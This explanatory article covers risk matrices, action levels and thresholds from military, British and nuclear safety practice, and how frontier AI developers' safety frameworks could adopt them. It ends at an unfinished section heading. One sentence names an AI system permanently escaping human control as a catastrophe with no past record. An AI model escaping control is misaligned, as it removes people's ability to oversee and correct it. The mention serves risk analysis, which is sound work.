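# Risk matrices and predefined action levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

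## What a risk matrix, an action level and a frontier safety framework are

A risk matrix is a table that sorts possible accidents by how bad they would be and how often people expect them to happen. One axis lists consequence classes, which are bands of harm such as 10 to 100 deaths. The other lists frequency classes, such as once in 100 to 1,000 years. Each cell gives the risk level for one combination of the two. Armed forces, aviation firms and offshore operators use risk matrices to decide which dangers to spend money and attention on first. The US Department of Defense put a five-by-four version into its system safety standard in 1984.

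An action level is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges a named party to take a stated action by a stated time. For example, a red mark on a bridge is an action level if a river authority must evacuate a street within two hours once the water passes it. The authority may also set an alert level, which is a lower trigger for preparation. Crews might load the boats when the water reaches a lower yellow mark, so that they are ready before it reaches the red one.

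A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that build these models have published such frameworks since 2023. Most of the frameworks tie safeguards to conditions that the company wrote down beforehand, and a few contain a simple risk matrix.

### Risk, frequency and probability

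The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Neither is enough on its own to judge a risk. Paper cuts, for example, are common among office workers but pose little risk because they are minor.

Likelihood in a risk matrix can be expressed as a frequency or a probability, which people often confuse. A frequency is the number of events per unit of time or exposure, such as two fires a year. A probability is the chance that something happens on a single trial, such as 1 in 10,000 each time a cook heats a pan of oil. Unlike a probability, a frequency can be greater than 1.

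The expected frequency of an event is its probability per trial multiplied by the number of trials in a given period. If a canteen heats oil 2,000 times a year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fire each time, it should expect 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 fires a year, or one every five years. If the canteen cooks twice as much, the expected frequency doubles, although the chance of fire each time stays the same.

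This matters for AI because the number of trials is so large. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had a one-in-a-billion chance per week of causing a particular harm with the system, there would still be about 36 such harms a year.

A frequency can be converted back to a probability if events occur independently at a steady average rate. At λ events per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At 0.2 fires a year, the canteen has an 18% chance of at least one fire within a year and an 86% chance within ten years. "A 20% risk of fire" therefore has no clear meaning without a time period, and it can't be placed in a row of a matrix until the period is given.

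### A matrix for a school canteen

The table below covers fires in a school canteen. The bands, levels and actions are all invented for illustration.

| How often the school expects such a fire | Minor: a scorched pan, nobody hurt | Serious: someone needs hospital treatment | Severe: someone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | **Medium.** The head cook retrains the staff within a month. | **High.** The head teacher takes the fryer out of use the same day. | **High.** The head teacher closes the kitchen the same day. |
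| Once in 1 to 50 years | **Low.** The head cook logs each fire on the day. | **Medium.** The head cook has an automatic extinguisher fitted over the fryer within a month. | **High.** The head teacher closes the kitchen the same day. |
| Less than once in 50 years | **Low.** The head cook logs each fire on the day. | **Low.** The head cook tests the extinguishers every term. | **Medium.** The head teacher has a fire engineer inspect the kitchen within three months. |

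The middle cell covers fires that put someone in hospital and are expected to happen between once a year and once in 50 years. This counts as a medium risk, so the head cook must have an automatic extinguisher fitted over the fryer within a month.

That is an estimate, then a label, then an order. Any of them can be wrong even if the other two are right, and different people may be responsible for each. The estimate might come from the fire log, the label from whoever drew up the table, and the order from whoever controls the budget.

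The risk level and the action are separate choices, although they appear in the same cell. The three Medium cells in the table each have a different action. A second school could copy every level but decide to close the kitchen for any medium risk, and its policy would be far stricter.

AI developers' frameworks also attach different actions to similarly named levels, so comparing the names shows very little about what each developer has promised to do. In the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's "High" level called for safeguards and security controls, Microsoft's for further review and mitigations, and Meta's for not releasing the model. Naver, the South Korean internet company, likewise ruled out deployment at "high risk".

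Taking the action may move the hazard to a different cell. If the new extinguisher cuts serious fires from one every 10 years to one every 100 years, the school moves that hazard down a row and the level falls to Low. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk. Whoever writes a table has to state whether its levels describe the kitchen before or after the extinguisher is installed, because that changes what the school must do next.

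### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI developers and regulators mostly use thresholds rather than full matrices. They measure different things, and that choice determines how hard a threshold is to check.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as a requirement for extra testing of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how much weight to give these thresholds. Some liked them because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers can game them and that they can quickly become ineffective. Respondents widely agreed, though, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues also doubt these thresholds because developers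 can now improve a model's performance by using more computation while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't include.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a typical one from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic relevant training enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline for comparison is the tools available in 2021. Developers can test for something like this, at least roughly, before anyone outside the company uses the model. For an attack to happen, someone must also want to carry it out, get past the safeguards, find the materials and succeed.

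A risk threshold sets a limit on harm, expressed as a likelihood together with a severity. An example with invented figures is that the model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point. Such a limit directly concerns the outcome people care about, but it is much harder to check than a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues use "risk threshold" more loosely, for any quantitative or qualitative limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers action. Their definition could also cover capability thresholds, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower sense when drafting.

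*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the AI Action Summit in France, reports that several participants raised the difficulty of translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold. A developer who decides that one percentage point of risk is too much still has to work out which test score corresponds to it.

Crossing a threshold does not always bring new safeguards. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says thresholds indicate when potential risks "warrant deeper inspection" and only in some cases heightened safeguards. A threshold can legitimately require only another round of tests, but readers should know when that is the case.

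### What the companies promised in Seoul

The idea of setting thresholds and responses together is older than most of the frameworks. METR, a non-profit that researches how to evaluate frontier models, says it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company policy followed that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same practice, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing.

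At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised that each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The next summit was due to take place in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

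The text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary and fairly specific about the parts a framework should have. Companies must:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them;
- monitor how close a model is to a threshold, as well as whether it has crossed;
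- set out the process they will follow if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and continue only if they assess that residual risk would stay below it;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold;
- assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry all this out.

The commitments let each company choose how to measure its thresholds. A company may use model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds. A company can therefore meet the commitments without stating a likelihood. There is also no common scale. Governments took up part of that problem at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to work together on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's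 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

By December 2025, METR counted twenty signatories and twelve published policies. Ten of the policies came from the original sixteen companies, and the other two came from Magic and NVIDIA. METR's list has no policy from the other six original companies, which are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

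Some of this is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. That last requirement is sensible because if the model has already reached every tier, the developer has decided nothing in advance.

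### If-then commitments

Most frameworks work through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated measure if a model meets a stated condition. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer commits to implementing enhanced security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model is found to be able to meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

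This is close to an action level. To become one, it would need a named decision-maker, a test for whether the model has the ability, including how much help counts as meaningful, and a deadline for putting the monitoring in place. Bengio and colleagues offer the sentence only as an illustration, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, found similarly vague commitments in them. This vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

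Some developers also add an alert level. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, pairs its capability thresholds with early warning tests that have their own alert thresholds.

Every cell of the canteen table is also an if-then commitment. For example, if the school expects a serious fire between once a year and once in 50 years, then the head cook fits the extinguisher. The AI developer's commitment depends on an ability rather than a frequency, so it can work without anybody estimating how often the harm would occur. But without a frequency, the commitment does not belong to any row of a risk matrix, so the developer cannot simply copy it into one.

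### No record to count from

The head cook can fill in the frequency from the fire log, and if one canteen has had too few fires to estimate it, the education authority can pool the logs of a thousand canteens. Nobody has such a log for AI catastrophes, because there is no series of past cases in which a model helped to build a weapon that killed thousands of people or an AI system permanently escaped human control. Bengio and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging AI risks. They add that frontier frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

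An empty record is not enough to justify choosing the bottom row, as the formula from earlier shows. Suppose a canteen has gone three years without a fatal fire. The chance of this is 97% if the true rate is one fire in 100 years, and still 55% if it is one in 5 years. The record is unsurprising at either rate, but under the table above the lower rate requires an inspection within three months and the higher one requires closing the kitchen today.

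AI developers have a less useful past record than this canteen, because each new frontier model can do things that its predecessors could not. Years without a catastrophe under weaker models are poor evidence about the next one. A developer who wants to use a risk matrix therefore has to estimate frequency from something other than a count of past events, or find a defensible way to set the action without a frequency estimate.

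## Building the matrix: consequence classes, frequency classes and limits

Industries with accident records build their matrices in much the same order. The drafters first define the loss they want to prevent and the unit of exposure over which they will count it. They then set consequence classes, followed by frequency classes, which usually each span a factor of ten. Next they decide which cells are intolerable, tolerable or acceptable, and they divide the total limit among the scenarios that could cause the loss. Each step involves a value judgement, and most of these judgements are hard to see in the finished table.

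The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is a good example to examine in detail. The tables below follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of revision E. A standards catalogue lists Change 1 to that revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current issue, so anyone drafting a contract should use its wording. DeLuca (2024) reported that reviewers had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that a revision F was possible.

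### The loss event and the unit of exposure

When drafters define a loss event, they decide whose harm counts and which causes they take responsibility for. The Department of Defense uses the term "mishap" for an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. "Unintentionally" makes sense for weapons, which are designed to cause harm. An AI developer that copied this definition would leave out a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen, one of the main harms that frontier safety frameworks address.

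They then need a denominator for each probability. The standard's appendix suggests several units, including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. Its example probabilities are not tied to any one unit, so a programme can change a hazard's risk level just by choosing a different one.

Suppose an aircraft has a fault that causes a fatal crash once in 10 million flight hours. Measured per flight hour, this is "Improbable" on the example scale and a Medium risk in the matrix. But if each aircraft flies 20,000 hours before it retires, the same fault has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash over the aircraft's life, which is "Occasional" and a High risk. An air force with 500 of these aircraft faces the same danger per aircraft and should expect one such crash over the life of the fleet.

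The hourly figure suits a pilot deciding whether to board, and the fleet total suits whoever is responsible for all the flights. For an AI model that could harm the public, a yearly total across all use is probably better, because most of the people at risk may never use the model. If use doubled, the number of deaths could double while the rate per conversation stayed the same.

### Consequence classes

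The Department of Defense uses four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it could have any one of the results listed for that category.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
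| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The table puts a death and a $10 million equipment loss in the same category. A programme that uses it will rate them the same if they are equally likely, whether or not anyone thinks they are equally bad. The cut-offs also separate similar outcomes. If two people go to hospital and recover fully, the result is Marginal, but if three do, it is Critical. Any set of bands will have edges like this, but the drafter should check which outcomes fall on each side.

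The bigger problem for AI is that the top category has no upper limit, so one death and 10,000 deaths both count as Catastrophic. This may be adequate for an armoured vehicle with a crew of four, but an AI developer who used the same categories would put every outcome from a single death to a global pandemic in one column. A safeguard that cut the likely toll from 100,000 deaths to 100 would not change the hazard's position in the matrix. A matrix for frontier models needs more columns at the top, perhaps 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and so on past a million.

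Counting deaths is a choice to give every death the same weight. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, for deaths from dreaded causes such as cancer, or for the fear of irreversible effects on future generations. Some authorities give certain groups extra protection. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk thresholds for people in schools, hospitals and prisons, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

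### Frequency classes

The standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. The last column gives example figures from the standard's appendix, which is non-mandatory guidance.

| Probability level | For one item | For the whole fleet | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
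| Probable (B) | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time in its life | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely in its life, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that people can assume it won't happen in its life | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
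| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten, but Remote spans a factor of 1,000. Engineers could make a hazard 500 times rarer, from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 750,000, and it would stay in the same row, so the improvement would not change its risk rating. Anyone adapting the table should split Remote into three rows. Improbable has no lower limit, so a hazard at 1 in 2 million shares a row with one at 1 in a billion.

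The words and figures don't always match, either. Something that "will happen several times" in an item's life cannot have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 over that life. The two are consistent only if the figure refers to a shorter exposure, such as a year or a single mission. The Department of Defense does require each programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, and it asks users to define the size of the fleet.

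The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a mishap occurs, but tells programmes to rely on the verbal descriptions when no such data exist. An AI developer would lack these data for most catastrophic harms. Two people can agree that a harm is "Remote" while one is thinking of 1 in 2,000 and the other of 1 in 500,000, so the words alone are a weak basis for an expensive decision.

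*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drawing on the international risk assessment standard IEC 31010, distinguishes numerical scales, verbal scales and, between the two, "semi-quantitative" scales made of numerical ranges. Ranges suit a harm that experts can estimate only roughly. But if the experts' estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, the hazard covers two tenfold rows, and the drafter must choose how to treat it. Using the more frequent row puts the burden of this uncertainty on the developer, while using the less frequent one puts it on the public.

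The Department of Defense lets a programme use the Eliminated row only if the hazard is gone. Training, warnings and protective equipment do not qualify, however good they are, because they leave the hazard in place. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not claim to have eliminated a dangerous ability by training the model to refuse requests for it. For software, the Department of Defense replaces the frequency axis with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

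### Which cells are intolerable?

The matrix combines the two sets of classes into four risk levels.

| | Negligible (4) | Marginal (3) | Critical (2) | Catastrophic (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent (A)** | Medium | Serious | High | High |
| **Probable (B)** | Medium | Serious | High | High |
| **Occasional (C)** | Low | Medium | Serious | High |
| **Remote (D)** | Low | Medium | Medium | Serious |
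| **Improbable (E)** | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Eliminated (F)** | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A death with a probability below 1 in a million gets the same label as a minor injury that happens all the time. Giving them the same label is a moral judgement about how to trade small, certain harms against large, unlikely ones. The drafters may have had good reasons for it, but they could not have reached it by calculation alone.

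A programme can go ahead with any risk in this matrix, even a High one, if the right authority accepts it. The levels therefore sort hazards by how much scrutiny they need. Programmes can change the definitions or the matrix only with formal approval, and they must derive the new version from the original. The Air Force (2014) put tighter limits on how its own program offices could alter the probability levels. These restrictions are sensible, because a programme could otherwise reclassify a High risk as Medium by changing the matrix or its definitions.

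The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, takes a different approach in its *Safety Management Manual*, where an example matrix has five severity classes and five likelihood classes and sorts the 25 cells into intolerable, tolerable and acceptable. An operator with an intolerable risk must reduce it immediately or stop the activity. The likelihood classes are defined in words, the lowest being "almost inconceivable", so the boundary between two classes depends heavily on who is rating the hazard. Neither of the two matrices gives the lowest risk level to a catastrophic event that is still possible, however unlikely.

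Drafters should leave at least one tolerable cell in the worst column. If every frequency of a harm is intolerable, estimating the frequency is wasted effort and a plain ban would be clearer. HSE accepts that society may refuse some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme, but British safety law has few outright bans. One is on the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain.

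### ALARP and the British limits

Many matrices borrow their three regions from an HSE document. In the unacceptable region, the activity must stop or become safer whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the tolerable region below it, the activity can continue only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable region, people generally regard the risk as insignificant. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, say that industry widely uses the HSE document to set the boundaries between these regions.

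HSE gives figures for one person's yearly risk of death:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that a worker should ordinarily face.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that others may impose on a member of the public in the wider interest of society.
- 1 in a million or less is broadly acceptable for both.

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. The lowest figure comes from a comparison with the background risk of death in ordinary life, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE points out that using electricity carries a risk of roughly 1 in a million a year and that people accept it for the benefits. They might not accept an equal risk from a technology they did not choose.

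The upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000, construction workers in Britain had a death rate of about 1 in 21,000 a year and service workers about 1 in 389,000, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the practical pressure on firms to reduce risk comes from ALARP and good practice. HSE expects firms to take recognised precautions whatever risk they estimate, such as fitting a guard to a machine even if someone uses it for only five minutes.

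Under ALARP, a firm has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't done it. It can refuse a safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites and which HSE has since withdrawn, gives figures for this comparison. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 on the ratio of cost to benefit that a firm could have to bear.

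A hypothetical plant has an expected 0.01 deaths a year. A £1 million relief system would halve that for 20 years, preventing 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths. Valuing each prevented death at £1.65 million gives a benefit of £165,000, so the system costs about six times its benefit. If the plant is near the unacceptable region and the regulator applies a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10, the firm must install the system. If the plant is near the bottom of the tolerable region and the ratio is 2, the firm can refuse. HSE admitted that it was still unclear how the ratio should rise with the risk.

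HSE is also stricter about new exposure than existing exposure. It advises planners against most significant housing developments near a chemical site if a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. HSE explains that refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little compared with altering an existing development. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position, since holding back a model is usually easier than withdrawing one that millions of people depend on.

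These figures had political as well as technical origins. HSE wrote the first version of its document on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations because Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, recommended it. Many experts then thought that numerical risks were too uncertain and too difficult for the public to grasp. HSE published them anyway, arguing that people should have an accurate account of the risks industry imposes on them.

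### The line on a graph of frequency against deaths

Safety engineers use a frequency-fatality line, or FN curve, to distinguish 50 separate deaths from 50 deaths in one explosion. Limits on one person's risk don't capture this difference. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten.

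HSE fixes one point on this graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the operators had made improvements. The national limit is therefore based on what a government tolerated at a single existing site. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush.

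To get a limit for larger accidents, someone has to draw a line through that point and choose its slope. The general formula is

F(N) = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^a

where a is 1 for a slope of −1 and 2 for a slope of −2. For 500 deaths, a slope of −1 gives 1/5,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 50,000 a year. A slope of −2 gives 1/5,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 500,000 a year.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
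|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

At a slope of −1, each tenfold band of deaths can contribute the same expected toll, about 0.023 deaths a year, so the drafter treats one accident that kills 500 people as roughly equivalent to ten that kill 50 each. At a slope of −2, the band from 500 to 5,000 deaths can contribute only a tenth as much as the band from 50 to 500, so the drafter treats large accidents as worse than their death tolls alone would imply.

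For chemical sites, HSE used a slope of −1 and placed the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower, which it called an assumption. It noted that recent research had questioned building extra aversion to large accidents into the mathematics. There is still a case for a steeper line when a disaster would overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government, because the immediate death toll leaves out much of the damage. The choice of slope matters far more for AI than for a chemical plant, because the gap between the two lines widens as deaths increase. The steeper line permits a frequency 10 times lower at 500 deaths and 20,000 times lower at a million. The Canvey Island studies provide no basis for choosing between the slopes at that scale.

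The drafter also has to convert the line into matrix cells. If the frequency rows break at powers of ten, the limit of 1 in 5,000 falls inside the row from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Marking the whole cell intolerable would forbid some risks that HSE tolerates, and marking it tolerable would permit accidents up to five times as often as the limit allows. It is easier to move the row boundaries to 1 in 5,000, 1 in 50,000 and so on. F is the frequency of accidents that cause N or more deaths, so accidents in the higher consequence classes count towards the same limit.

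When a risk crossed the line, HSE did not always compel the firm to reduce it. Its stated policy was not to compel firms purely because an accident could kill many people at once. Instead, it asked them to make low-cost or reasonable-cost improvements voluntarily. This makes the criterion a weaker precedent for AI developers who cite it to support a hard limit.

### Sharing the limit among scenarios

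A matrix usually rates one scenario at a time, but HSE's limit applies to a whole "major industrial activity". That can mean all the chemical units one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. If a site has 20 scenarios that could each kill 50 people, and each is exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, every scenario would pass, but the site's total would be 1 in 250 a year, 20 times its limit.

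Dividing the limit among the scenarios before rating them fixes this. If 20 scenarios share a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year equally, each gets 1 in 100,000. For accidents that kill 500 or more people, the slope of −1 lowers the total limit to 1 in 50,000 a year, so each scenario gets 1 in a million.

Equal shares are simple but often wasteful, because some scenarios are much harder to prevent than others. Suppose the site cannot get one scenario below 1 in 10,000 without closing. That scenario uses half the total, so the other 19 must share the remaining 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 190,000 each. Whoever agrees to this is asking the other 19 teams to make up the difference. That may be reasonable if their improvements are cheap, but it shifts risk between groups of neighbours.

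Drafters should also reserve part of the total for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Reserving a fifth would lower each equal share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 125,000. For frontier AI a fifth is probably too little, since new models keep gaining abilities and the list of scenarios is certainly incomplete. Drafters should also settle the list before anyone estimates frequencies. Otherwise a team with one scenario at 1 in 20,000 could split it into ten versions at 1 in 200,000 each, and all ten would meet the limit.

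Aviation's best-known safety figure is a share of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The usual derivation starts from older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. About a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this severity, and divided by 100 to get one in a billion for each. The 100 was a round number, and the starting point relied on a judgement that the existing safety record was an acceptable minimum.

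HSE sets its limit per site, so the national risk grows with the number of sites. If Britain had 1,000 sites at the limit, it should expect an accident killing 50 or more people every five years. Likewise, if ten AI developers each allowed themselves a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for the same harm, the public would face a combined frequency of 1 in 500 a year. No developer can fix this by improving its own matrix. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators are the most legitimate body to define such limits, and the need to divide a total among competing companies is a strong reason to agree.

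## Attaching actions to levels: who must do what, and by when

A risk level such as "High" changes nothing unless somebody has to do something about it. A usable action level has five parts:

- a trigger that people can observe
- a stated action
- a deadline
- a person with the authority to act
- a condition for standing down

The river authority described earlier has some of these. Once the water passes the red mark, the authority must evacuate the street within two hours. But the rule doesn't name the person responsible, and if the duty officer needs permission from a director who is asleep, much of the two hours may be gone before the evacuation starts. The authority also hasn't decided when residents can go home. If the water drops an inch below the mark, an official has to decide on the spot, while tired residents ask to be let back in.

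The US military and nuclear industry have used action levels for decades. Their systems are worth studying in detail because each is strong in some of the five parts and weak in others.

### Who may accept a risk under MIL-STD-882E

In the US military's matrix, the risk level determines who must sign off on a hazard. The Air Force summarises the policy in a set of slides.

| Risk level | Who may accept the risk | Must the users' representative formally agree? |
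|---|---|---|
| High | The Component Acquisition Executive, who runs purchasing for a whole service | Yes |
| Serious | A Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

Somebody must accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A new aircraft with a High risk, for example, cannot start test flights until somebody has signed for that risk. Each signature covers one configuration of the system, used in a stated way and in a stated environment. If engineers later fit a heavier missile and the risk goes up, the programme needs a new signature.

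The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the system. This is a useful check, because the officials who sign also want the programme delivered on time. An AI developer that copied the rule would have to decide who represents the public.

The trigger is the weakest part. A fault that could kill someone is a Serious risk if its probability is just above 1 in a million, and a senior officer and the users must agree to accept it. If the probability is just below that, the risk is Medium and the program manager can accept it alone. A manager who is behind schedule has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and testing is unlikely to prove it wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Someone outside the program should therefore make the estimate, or at least check it.

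Signing also doesn't make the system itself safer. It makes one person answerable, who may then demand a better design, but every official could sign everything and still comply with the policy.

The standard defers to the Department of Defense's 5000-series instructions for the list of signatories. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) replaced the systems engineering part of an older instruction, so anyone drafting a contract should check the authorities in the newer document.

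### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Action Matrix

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to supervise each nuclear power plant. Its inputs are performance indicators that operators report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns, and faults that NRC inspectors find. Each input gets a colour.

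For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the plant's core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that would badly damage the reactor's fuel. The NRC has long used these boundaries:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
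| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 in 50,000 a year, and a broken backup pump raises it to 1 in 5,000, an increase of 0.00018 a year while the pump stays broken. If the pump was broken for a whole year, the finding is Red. If it was broken for a month, the increase averaged over the year is 0.00018 ÷ 12 = 0.000015, or about 1 in 67,000, so the finding is Yellow. If it was broken for two weeks, the finding is White. The colour therefore depends on both how important the pump is and how long it was broken, and inspectors often have to infer when it broke.

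The NRC (2026) rates faults in emergency planning without estimating core damage frequency, because it requires emergency planning as a matter of prudence.

In the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026, the colours determine a plant's column, and the column determines the response.

| Column | Trigger | What the operator must do | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
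| 1 | All inputs are Green, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Correct the faults | Carries out routine inspections |
| 2 | Other White inputs | Find the causes and correct them | Adds an inspection; a branch chief or division director meets the operator |
| 3 | One Yellow | Find the causes, including any in the plant's safety culture | Adds a broader inspection; the regional head meets senior managers |
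| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Write an improvement plan and commission an outside review of safety culture | Adds its deepest inspection and puts the operator's commitments in a formal letter; the agency's top staff official meets senior managers |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Stop operating | Orders a shutdown |

The matrix names the official responsible at each step, so a plant manager knows whom to expect. The deadlines are looser, and the NRC tells its staff to complete the extra inspections "in a timely manner". A company in column 4 should meet the five-member Commission within six months, but the Commission can take longer.

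Column 5 carries the harshest action and has the vaguest trigger. The NRC has to conclude that it lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public, and no combination of colours is enough to put a plant there. In column 4, the formal letter is the only mandatory regulatory action, and staff only have to consider the others, including a shutdown order. An operator can therefore predict an extra inspection with some confidence, but not a shutdown.

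The rules for ending extra oversight are the best part of the system. A plant stays in its column until it passes the extra inspection, even if the indicator that put it there has returned to Green. The NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour, which stays in place until inspectors are satisfied. To leave column 4, a plant must also meet the conditions in the formal letter, and regional staff may continue some of the extra supervision for up to two years. An AI developer could use the same approach. If a model crosses a threshold on one test and scores below it on the next, the safeguards should stay until someone has explained the change.

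The NRC also has a procedure for departing from the matrix. A regional office writes a memo setting out the required action, the action it proposes instead, and its reasons. The agency's Executive Director for Operations must approve the memo, tell the Commission and make it public. The departure can increase or reduce the response, but it cannot move the plant to another column.

### How the NRC loosened the matrix in 2026

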